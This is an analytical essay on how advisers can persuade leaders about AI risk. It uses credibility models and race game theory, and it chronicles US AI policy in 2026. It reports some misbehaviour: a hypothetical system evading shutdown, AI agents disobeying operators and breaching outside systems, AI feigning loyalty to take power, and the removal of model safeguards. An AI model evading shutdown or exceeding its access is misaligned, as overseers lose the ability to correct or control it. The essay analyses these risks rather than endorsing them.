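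Kapoor and Narayanan recommend policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. This works for cheap measures, such as a manual off switch, but doesn't settle what to do about expensive ones. If experts disagreed about the grid as much as those forecasters did about extinction, the five-year ban would be worth about 15 billion at a probability of 3 percent and about 1.9 billion at 0.38 percent. Whether the ban is worth its cost therefore depends on a probability that Kapoor and Narayanan consider unknowable.

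Both sides have a point, but they are partly answering different questions. A number can be too unreliable to justify a ban and still express an adviser's belief more honestly than the phrase "a serious risk". The experiments on uncertainty suggest that one adviser who gives a probability and a range risks little credibility. Two advisers whose estimates differ eightfold show the prime minister the kind of disagreement that damages credibility most. They might do better to agree on a single wide range before the meeting, provided they explain why it is wide. No experiment seems to have tested this on officials.

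### The price of a false alarm

Failed forecasts can damage an adviser's credibility more than giving a wide range does. Suppose the prime minister thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful adviser would warn about a safe system 10 percent of the time, and an alarmist 80 percent of the time. Either would warn about a real danger 90 percent of the time. The adviser's first warning would raise the prime minister's estimate of the chance that the danger is real from 5 percent to between 9 and 10 percent.

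Then it turns out there was no danger. Alarmists give eight times as many false alarms as careful advisers, so the prime minister should now think there is only a one in nine chance that the adviser is careful. The adviser's next warning, about a different system, would raise the prime minister's belief in the danger from 5 percent to only about 6, so a single false alarm has made this adviser nearly as unconvincing as the one who sells off-switches.

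Before the Gulf War of 1991, Carl Sagan, who had helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could rise high enough to damage harvests across much of Asia. The wells burned for months, but little of the smoke rose that far, and harvests in Asia survived. Sagan admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). Critics of nuclear winter have used the failed prediction against the theory ever since, although oil wells and burning cities differ in ways that affect how high smoke rises.

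Advisers can lose credibility when a disaster they warned about doesn't happen, even if they said it was unlikely. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a serious blackout at 2 percent a year. The chance of ten years without one is then about 82 percent, compared with 95 percent if the true risk were 0.5 percent a year, so a decade without a blackout is hardly evidence against the adviser. But a prime minister may remember only that someone predicted a blackout and it never came. An adviser who writes down at the start what would count as being wrong, such as no failed shutdowns in the next 2,000 trials, has a better defence than one who explains probability afterwards.

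### Who gains from the warning?

Speakers should be more believable when they have something to lose by speaking. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). They had school students read either a convicted criminal's or a prosecutor's opinions on how much power prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for prosecutors to have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for them to have more.

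The formula gives the same answer. Suppose a company that would lose a lot of money from regulation has a 50 percent chance of asking for rules if its product is dangerous, and a 2 percent chance if the product is safe. If it asks, someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance of danger should raise that to about 57 percent. That is a much larger increase than the careful adviser achieved, even though the company is much less likely to speak up about a real danger.

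AI companies can meet with suspicion when they call for regulation, even though they might seem to be ideal messengers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies supported it. On 14 September the American vice president, JD Vance, told reporters that it felt "a little bit weird" for so many AI companies to be begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to "a bit of a Trojan horse" (IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026)).

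Vance did not name a company or explain what he thought was inside the horse. He had been more specific at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where he suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small one. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, a commentary in From the New World that supports the Paris speech, quotes him as saying that the loudest calls for regulation often come from those with "an incumbent advantage in the market". In December 2026, Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* quoted two Axios journalists who took the companies' fears at face value, but added that the companies might just want to block new competitors.

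Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry bending regulation to serve itself. Critics on the left make the same charge but want a different remedy. Noah (2026), in *The New Republic* article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but objects that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic". For instance, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf would rather have existing regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

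The companies reply that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom", as Amodei puts it. On this view, a company that slows down alone loses customers to less careful rivals, so it has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, without waiting for its rivals to do so.

Karpf doubts that this promise is worth much. Bank supervisors have power because the law puts them in banks, whereas a company can remove evaluators it has invited. Evaluators who sit beside much better paid engineers may also hope the company will hire them. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that, as of 16 September, none of the companies had said which upcoming models it would delay because of the new caution.

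Some companies may want rules simply because they expect the government to interfere anyway and would rather it did so predictably. They can have this motive even if they don't want to hurt competitors and aren't especially afraid of their own products. By June 2026 the American government had restricted Anthropic's models through export controls and managed the launch of one of OpenAI's. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports that executives found this improvised approach worse than anything the previous administration had proposed.

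Listeners who agree on all the technical questions can therefore still disagree about what a company's request means. Someone who thinks regulation would hurt the company should use something like the 0.5 and 0.02 above and become much more worried, whereas someone who thinks the company would gain should use something like 0.9 and 0.8 and hardly react. Vance's remark fits the second view, though it was a public position. He also stressed the need to stay ahead of China, which gives him a reason to prefer that view.

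Even if Vance is right about the companies' motives, that doesn't show that AI is safe. A drug company that profits from selling a vaccine may be telling the truth about the disease. If the chance that the companies would warn of danger is 0.9 when AI is dangerous and 0.8 when it is safe, their warning still makes danger slightly more likely. Suspicion about their motives is a good reason to ignore what they say about the danger and investigate it in some other way.

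Companies could make the first view more plausible by doing things they would avoid if they only wanted an advantage, such as delaying a profitable model, accepting liability for harm, or supporting rules that exempt small competitors. Some of their employees have similarly been willing to give up their shares to speak freely.

Technical evidence has an advantage over a company's general expression of alarm because someone else can check it. Suppose the firm that sells off-switches reports that the grid system evaded shutdown, and the prime minister's belief rises only from 5 to 6 percent. The prime minister then asks a government laboratory to repeat the trials. If the laboratory is as reliable as the careful adviser and also gives a warning, the prime minister's belief rises to about 35 percent, compared with 32 percent if the firm had never spoken.

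## When does an argument about power make a leader want the technology more?

A prime minister who believes that the grid system might ignore an order to shut down can still want it, if it seems to offer enough power. Advisers who argue from status can strengthen that wish by accident, because one of their claims is that whoever gets the technology first will dominate everyone else. Their other claim, that nobody will control the technology and so the winner will end up as powerless as the loser, has the opposite effect. The subtitle of an essay by Anthony Aguirre, promoted by the website Keep the Future Human, makes this second claim about superintelligent AI agents: they "would absorb power, not grant it".

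Warning that a technology is dangerous and calling it a prize both start from the premise that it is extremely powerful, so a speaker who means to warn a leader can easily persuade them to want it. The 1939 letter to Roosevelt warned of a terrible weapon, and his government went on to build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump's slogan "whoever wins AI, wins", which treats AI's power as a reason to win the race for it.

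### How dangerous does a race have to be?

A small model shows when the danger outweighs the prize. Suppose two countries could each build a superintelligent system. The leader of one would win a race with chance w, gaining V, and would lose S if the rival won. Whoever wins loses control of the system with chance q, which costs the leader D. If both countries hold back, the leader gains and loses nothing. Then:

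value of racing = (1 − q)A − qD, where A = wV − (1 − w)S

A is what the race would be worth if the winner were sure to stay in control. Racing beats joint restraint when q is below A ÷ (A + D).

With the made-up values w = 0.6, V = 100, S = 50 and D = 200, A is 60 − 20 = 40, and the threshold is 40 ÷ 240, or about 17 percent. A leader who puts the chance of losing control at 25 percent should therefore prefer joint restraint.

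To be taken seriously, the adviser now tells the leader that superintelligence would dominate every market and battlefield. If this doubles V, A rises to 100 and the threshold to about 33 percent. The leader still believes the danger is 25 percent but now prefers to race. To prevent this, the adviser has to make the loss of control seem worse as well. If D also doubles, the threshold falls to 20 percent and the leader favours restraint again.

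Warning a leader about a rival's victory strengthens the case for a treaty if the leader thinks one is possible, and for racing if not. If the adviser convinces the leader that a rival's victory would be twice as bad, S rises to 100 and the threshold falls to about 9 percent, because the leader might lose the race. The same fear makes stopping while the rival carries on a worse option.

The table gives the value of each outcome to the leader with the original numbers, assuming that a country that races alone is sure to win:

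| | q = 10% | q = 25% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | +16 | −20 | −56 |
| The leader races alone | +70 | +25 | −20 |
| The leader restrains alone | −65 | −87.5 | −110 |

Restraining alone is the worst outcome in every column. If q is the same whoever builds the system, a leader who drops out still faces the danger and gives up any chance of winning. Racing against a rival beats restraining alone by (1 − q)w(V + S), which is positive unless loss of control is certain. Fear alone therefore doesn't give the leader a reason to stop first, so the adviser also needs an agreement that the leader can trust.

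Katzke and Futerman (2024) give a similar example in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these two outcomes equally bad, it will build the system, despite the danger to everyone, including itself.

### What kind of agreement would a leader keep?

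In the middle column of the table, both countries would be better off if both held back than if both raced, but each would do better still by cheating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty then needs inspections and penalties strong enough to deter cheating. When q is above V ÷ (V + D) (also a third here), as in the last column, neither country gains by cheating. Each leader will hold back if confident enough that the other is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, and argue that a race to superintelligence would be one.

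Their argument starts from what advocates of racing assume about the prize, that the first superintelligence would defeat any army, including those with nuclear weapons. To do that before rivals caught up or intervened, the system would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat any superpower could also defeat the one that built it. So a leader can't easily believe both that V is enormous and that q and D are small.

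This is a good reply to the strongest form of the prize claim. But a leader could expect only a moderate, lasting advantage, which might still be worth racing for. Katzke and Futerman also take no position on how likely loss of control is, and in the model a trust dilemma arises only if it is fairly likely.

The trust needed falls as the danger grows. At q = 40 percent, the leader should keep to an agreement if the chance that the rival is secretly racing is below about 27 percent. At q = 50 percent, that limit rises to about 53 percent. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could provide enough assurance, because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which are easier to tell apart from ordinary civilian AI. They concede that the inspectors' job would be harder if developers could spread the training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

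A bigger prize also makes restraint harder in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models a different kind of agreement. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it may still finish first, and its system is then safe. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with low uncertainty about the technology. By the model's formulas, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival once a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It should pause even while the rival races once the catastrophe would be about 8.9 times as bad. If the loser of a safe race would keep 30 percent of what the winner gets, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

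The two models differ on which country gains more from restraint. If restraint means that nobody builds the system, the weaker country gains more. A rival with a 40 percent chance of winning has an A of only 10 and prefers joint restraint once q passes about 5 percent. If restraint means going slowly and safely, the stronger country gains more because it will probably still finish first, while the weaker one is tempted to neglect safety. An adviser might therefore find it easier to persuade a leader who is ahead to accept a slowdown, and one who is behind to accept a complete halt.

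Roussel and colleagues argue that such agreements are becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a grave danger. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and government summits since 2023. But they hold other factors constant, and if the gains leaders expect from the technology have grown just as fast, agreements are no more plausible than before.

### How a race can create the danger

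In the simple model the chance of losing control is fixed, but a hurried project may be more dangerous than a careful one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much risk competing teams would choose to run. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and picks a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is the chance that its AI is safe.

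How many corners a team cuts depends on its "enmity" towards the others. At 0, it doesn't care who succeeds. At 1, it regards a rival's safe success as being as bad as a disaster. For two teams, when skipping all precautions gains as much as the largest possible gap in capability, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
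| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

With five teams instead of two, the top left figure rises to 80 percent. Information about competitors adds to the danger because a team that knows one is close behind has more reason to cut corners. An adviser who tells a prime minister how close the rival is and how terrible its victory would be may therefore encourage the recklessness the adviser is warning about.

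The exact percentages mean little because they depend on simple assumptions, and no team in the model can refuse to race. But dropping out alone can make sense if racing itself raises the danger. For example, if an unhurried rival would lose control only 10 percent of the time, leaving the race would be worth −65 to the leader in the first model. That is better than racing if a race pushes the danger above about 44 percent.

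### Does talk of a race make people want to race?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that race rhetoric could itself encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. They suggested looking for ways to describe AI that encourage cooperation. Their warning is plausible, but few researchers have tested it.

The most direct test is an older survey experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some Americans read an article in which a security official said the country should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read a warning, quoting either Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking, that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war. The article quoting Musk reduced support for more spending on military AI by 27 percent. The article quoting Hawking and the one about staying ahead of China had little effect.

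This doesn't show that race framing is harmless. Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the official's article may have added little. The two articles about war differed in both messenger and appeal, with Hawking's stressing the good of all humanity, so it isn't clear why only Musk's worked. Many people also didn't see military investment and cooperation with China as alternatives, and their support for one was almost unrelated to their support for the other.

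In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 Americans, 39 percent supported developing AI weapons, but 53 percent did if another country was building them (Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025)). For AI in general, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. But when pollsters asked voters to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Leadership probably looks more important when the question doesn't ask people to weigh it against safety.

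A vivid account of conflict might even make cooperation seem more likely. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot study of 42 people in which a scenario about an AI-driven conflict was associated with a higher estimate of the chance that the United States and China would pause AI development together (19 percent rather than 13). The sample is far too small to rely on, and people can expect an agreement without wanting one.

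No published experiment appears to have tested race framing about AI on senior officials. The nearest evidence is a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom had worked in government (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Respondents still disagreed about whether to race or hold back. Under the model, one explanation is that people who fear losing control may still want to race if they don't expect the rival to stop.

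The survey can't show whether that is their reason. The researchers recruited people through professional networks, which probably attracted those already interested in AI risks. They also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Members of Congress have used the AI race to argue for very different policies. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes Republicans using it to support coal power and faster permits, and a Democrat, Gregory Meeks, using it to argue for restricting chip sales to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Senator Ted Cruz has used it to argue against "European-style regulations". These are public positions, and the legislators may have wanted these policies anyway. Blake Moore, a Republican, worried that people kept repeating the phrase without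 a strategy. An adviser who invokes the race to get a politician's attention therefore has little control over which policies the politician will use it to support.

Talk of a race can also make the rival more likely to race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Chinese policy has concentrated on spreading AI through the economy, and that American companies exaggerated China's pursuit of human-level AI to win contracts and avoid regulation. It reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said American government talk of racing for dominance made it very hard to argue for safety in China. This is one person's remark, but it is easy to see how such talk could backfire. At q = 25 percent, a leader who believes the rival is holding back may race alone in the hope of gaining 25, but ends up with −20 if the rival then joins in. Rendall and colleagues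 likewise doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it.

### Warning leaders about coups

A leader can also want the technology for power within a country. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit by replacing these people with systems loyal to one person. A president might openly demand such systems for the army. The head of an AI company might secretly train a model to be loyal, then use it to build later models with the same loyalty. A few people with sole access to the best AI could also use it to design weapons or hack the army's robots.

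Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to try to use AI to seize power. Many of them are also the people an adviser would want to warn. A prime minister who hears that a general or a company head could overthrow the government has a strong reason to want safeguards. A president who already commands the army may see the same facts as a way to gain more power.

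Whether a leader can expect to gain from a world without safeguards depends on their chance of being the one who seizes power. Suppose that whoever succeeds gains 100 and each of the others loses 50. A leader with a 60 percent chance of succeeding gains 40 on average, while one with a 20 percent chance loses 20. A leader with a one in three chance breaks even.

Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders should support safeguards if they reason from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who would end up in charge. If five people each had a 20 percent chance of winning, all five would be better off agreeing to rules. But leaders don't have to reason this way, and the argument will be least persuasive to someone who already expects to win. This is a good reason to agree on the rules early, while nobody is clearly ahead.

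Forethought also suggests that leaders might think of seizing power only once they see a clear opportunity, and a vivid briefing could show them one. An adviser could focus on safeguards instead, such as buying military AI from several suppliers, checking models for hidden loyalties, and ensuring that no one person commands enough AI systems to take over. Legislators and judges may be a safer audience than a president, because few of them could hope to stage a coup themselves.

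A warning about losing control of AI may persuade a leader who is tempted by the power it offers more than an argument about power would. As Forethought points out, AI systems that only pretended to be loyal could help someone to power and then take it for themselves. Nobody seems to have tested how leaders react to any of these warnings.

### Is it manipulative to appeal to a leader's interests?

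An adviser could appeal to a vain prime minister's wish for a place in history, and might succeed whether or not the grid system was dangerous. Critics of status-based framing can reasonably call this manipulation, because an appeal to vanity, like an appeal to fear, can win a decision without improving the prime minister's understanding of the risk.

The usual reply is that a true statement about someone's interests is a legitimate reason for them to act. A doctor who tells a smoker that cigarettes may kill them appeals to self-interest and causes fear, but the fear is warranted. An adviser who tells the prime minister "You may not be able to switch it off" is being just as fair if the shutdown trials support the warning. The warning becomes manipulative if the adviser exaggerates the results, or hopes that the prime minister will be too alarmed to ask about them.

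An adviser can mislead even with true statements by leaving things out, such as by describing the 4 trials in which the system evaded shutdown without mentioning the other 196. One test is whether the argument would still persuade the leader if the adviser explained why they chose it. An adviser could openly say, "I raised this because you care about control, and the trials suggest you could lose it." Mentioning the leader's statue to appeal to their vanity would fail the test.

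Leaders also differ from patients because they make decisions for other people. The factory owners might stop funding the prime minister's party after a blackout, but saying so invites the prime minister to settle a public question for a private reason. An appeal to votes is easier to defend, because elections are supposed to make politicians care about what happens to voters. An appeal to reputation falls in between, because it can encourage a leader to think about the long term or to prefer whatever will look impressive.

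Avoiding all such appeals can also do harm. A prime minister might ignore the trials but listen to a truthful remark about their own legacy. If a January blackout would kill 40 people, an adviser who withholds that remark to keep the argument purely technical is putting those people at risk. It seems better to make the remark and present the trials with it, so that the prime minister can check whether the danger is real.

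In their paper, Katzke and Futerman appeal openly to interests. They state the assumptions of people who want to race, then argue from those assumptions that a country concerned with its own survival should prefer an agreement. Anyone, including the country's rival, can check the reasoning.

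## How have American, Chinese and British leaders responded to warnings about AI?

In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from using two of the world's most advanced AI models, and their developer withdrew them for everyone. Three months later President Donald Trump called the dangers of AI a hoax. By contrast, a Chinese Communist Party journal and the British prime minister both warned in November that people could lose control of AI, but neither warning came with a new law.

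Much of the American story comes from unnamed officials who want to look good in it. These are the main public events:

| Date in 2026 | What Trump said | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Testing might get in the way of America's lead | Postponed an order on voluntary testing |
| 2 June | | Issued a weaker version of the order |
| 12–30 June | | Barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, then relented |
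| 13–14 September | The danger is a hoax, and "whoever wins AI, wins" | |
| 24–26 September | No brakes on AI and no cooperation with China | Agreed with China on a dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 29 September | | Renamed AI in official documents and made a voluntary accord with AI companies |
| 20 November | He and Xi Jinping will do "joint guardrails" | |

### Washington's change of mind in the spring

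Until the spring of 2026 the Trump administration generally opposed AI regulation, partly because it feared losing America's lead over China. In April Anthropic released a model called Mythos only to selected companies and agencies, because the model seemed very good at hacking. They were supposed to use it to fix weaknesses in their own systems. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), people have argued ever since about who should have access to it.

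With Mythos, officials no longer had to rely on forecasts of what AI might do. According to Tech Brew, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 probably forced the White House to change course. Many of the measures officials began to discuss, including safety evaluations, had been in the Biden administration's rules, which Trump had scrapped the year before. A demonstration of AI's abilities may therefore have persuaded the White House when earlier arguments had not.

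But Trump's advisers changed at about the same time. David Sacks, who had championed deregulation as Trump's AI "czar", left that post in late March. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took over much of his role, and both had a reputation for caring more about security. The government may have changed its position because of the new models, or because people who were easier to persuade had gained influence.

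On 18 May, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, sent him a letter urging him to have the government test and approve the most powerful models before release (Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026)). The letter can't have prompted the executive order that Trump planned to sign three days later, because officials had already worked out its terms with AI companies. The order was also milder than the letter's proposal, since it would have let companies volunteer their models for testing up to 90 days before release.

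Trump called off the signing of the order on 21 May, when company heads were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony (Fortune, 2026). He told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

Unnamed insiders give a different account. The Daily Beast quotes a senior White House official as saying that Sacks contacted Trump and told him he was making a mistake. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken to Trump in the hours before. One of the sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the three men may only have confirmed what he already thought. A government official also said that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space", which is a good reason to treat all these accounts with caution.

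Less than two weeks later, Trump signed a version that cut the testing period to a month (PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026)). Chatham House reports that lobbying had weakened it. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the head of the National Security Agency decide which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. One clause bars reading the scheme as a compulsory licence. Officials acted only on hacking ability, which they had already seen. Whatever they had come to believe about the danger of AI escaping its makers' control, the order does not address it.

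### From voluntary testing to a ban in ten days

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a secret letter to deny foreign nationals anywhere access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. The Harvard Law Review observed that the government had in effect withdrawn a technology worldwide. The government later let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that the letter amounted to the compulsory approval that Trump's order had ruled out.

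Fable 5 was a public version of Mythos with safeguards to stop people using it for hacking. Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, wrote on X that someone had warned the government that people could remove the model's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. He alleged that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had dismissed the problem as minor and refused to fix it. A person close to the White House told Semafor that the information came from Amazon (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) identifies a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as the trigger.

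If these accounts are right, this is the clearest case in 2026 of a technical warning that quickly led to action. The warning concerned a specific fault that the government's own experts could check. Amazon was also easier to believe because, like the criminal who argued for stronger prosecutors, it had something to lose: it has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, so it could benefit from a rival's trouble.

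The fault probably mattered more because of who might exploit it. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists fears of cyberattacks and of unauthorised Chinese access alongside Jassy's warning. Semafor adds that China might have copied the model through distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. An official who cared only about beating China would have had reason to act on the same report.

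Hostility to Anthropic is another possible cause. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were still in court in June. But OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the government, also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request. This suggests that officials were worried about what the models could do as well as who had made them.

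The government gave up little by acting. The action mainly hurt Anthropic, its customers and allies such as the European Union, which had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it within days.

### Amodei's essay and the "High IQ" president

Anthropic's relations with the government seemed to have improved by September 2nd, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the company as "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration*). Within a week, current and former Anthropic researchers were warning publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. There were also reports that AI agents had disobeyed their operators and got into outside systems.

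On 12 September Amodei published an essay with a three-step plan to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed it almost immediately. Musk's support was striking because he had spoken to Trump just before Trump dropped the May order, although Axios' sources did not say what Musk had advised. Amodei's argument was mostly analytic by the resignation test.

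Trump first replied the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said that unnamed "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026)). He said he wanted to keep America ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

On 14 September Trump went much further, writing on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called the campaign against AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel" (The New Daily's *Trump: Only AI safeguard needed is 'high IQ president'* (2026)). In another post he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and likened it to the investigation into his links with Russia.

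Trump treated the warning as an attack on his standing, even though nobody had mentioned his standing. Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump has come to see the AI boom as his own and calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. This is a journalist's interpretation, but it fits the posts. Similarly, a prime minister who has called the new grid system the pride of the nation may take the shutdown trials as a personal insult.

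Trump's posts also show how easily people can mean different things by control. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and gave the restraint of Amodei as an example. The researchers had warned that nobody might be able to control the machines, and Trump replied that he could control the people who make them. Both claims could be true, since a president may be able to prosecute a company's head and still be unable to stop a system that its makers cannot control.

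### Was "hoax" a belief or a sales pitch?

Trump's posts are weak evidence of what he believed. *The real reason Trump is standing behind AI* (Marcus, 2026) and *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (Raw Story, 2026) both cite a New York Times report that identifies the economy as his government's central concern. According to Marcus's summary, Trump was playing down fears about AI for economic reasons. Raw Story relies on insiders' accounts to describe a private debate among officials about whether AI could destabilise the economy.

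An economic motive for calling the danger a hoax is plausible. *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the largest computing companies had spent nearly $1 trillion more on AI since 2024 than AI had earned. Such a boom depends on confident investors, and an alarmed president could frighten them. A president who wanted to protect share prices would probably call the danger a hoax whether or not he believed in it, so listeners can learn little from the claim.

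The wish to win votes explains Trump's position less well. The midterm elections were seven weeks away and his approval rating was near a record low. In a Quinnipiac poll from around the same time, 74 percent of Americans said they did not trust AI executives, and only 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives. If Trump had cared only about winning the election, he might have attacked the AI companies and regulated them. He did attack Amodei, but he dismissed fears that data centres would lose Republicans votes.

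Distrust of the people giving the warnings may have contributed. Vance compared the companies' request for regulation to a Trojan horse, and Sacks had been describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated campaign linked to the election and to competition from open-source AI. If the president believed this, he could have ignored Amodei's evidence even if he had no wish to protect the stock market.

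### The advisers behind the posts

Trump's officials took the danger more seriously than his posts suggested. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reported that senior officials had met almost daily in recent months to plan possible guardrails. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) cited reporting by The Atlantic that officials disagreed about regulation. Wiles and Bessent seemed open to it, while Lutnick wanted the government to stay out of the way. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut ties with Anthropic in the dispute over its contract terms.

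*Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) described the split on 2 September, before Amodei's essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused it.

An official's reported views are a poor guide to what that official will do. Lutnick supposedly wanted the government to keep out, but his department had sent the June letter, the strictest measure of the year. Influence did not depend on a formal job either. Sacks had given up his post before the call that reportedly stopped the May order. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence as passing from him to a broader group that included Lutnick, yet in September Trump's language still resembled Sacks's. Convincing the official in charge may therefore not be enough if a trusted outsider can telephone the president afterwards.

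Congress was not about to settle the matter. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, considered agreement on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in September?

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a three-day summit less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. Fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The warnings had therefore at least got the leaders' attention.

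Trump made no promises, writing on 24 September that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)), but this is only his account of what China wanted.

The American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

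A mistake by an AI system may have made the channel seem more urgent. On 18 September the journalist Katie Bo Lillis reported that the American military had rushed to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report written with AI's help wrongly claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to her story, the error "almost started a war". Bessent discussed the channel with Chinese officials that weekend. But the two governments had been planning talks on AI risks before the story came out, so the incident can't explain the meeting unless officials had known about it for some time.

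Ordinary diplomacy could also explain the result. Leaders need something to announce at summits, and a channel doesn't require either side to give up computing power. A channel is useful if an AI system causes a crisis, but it doesn't make such a crisis less likely.

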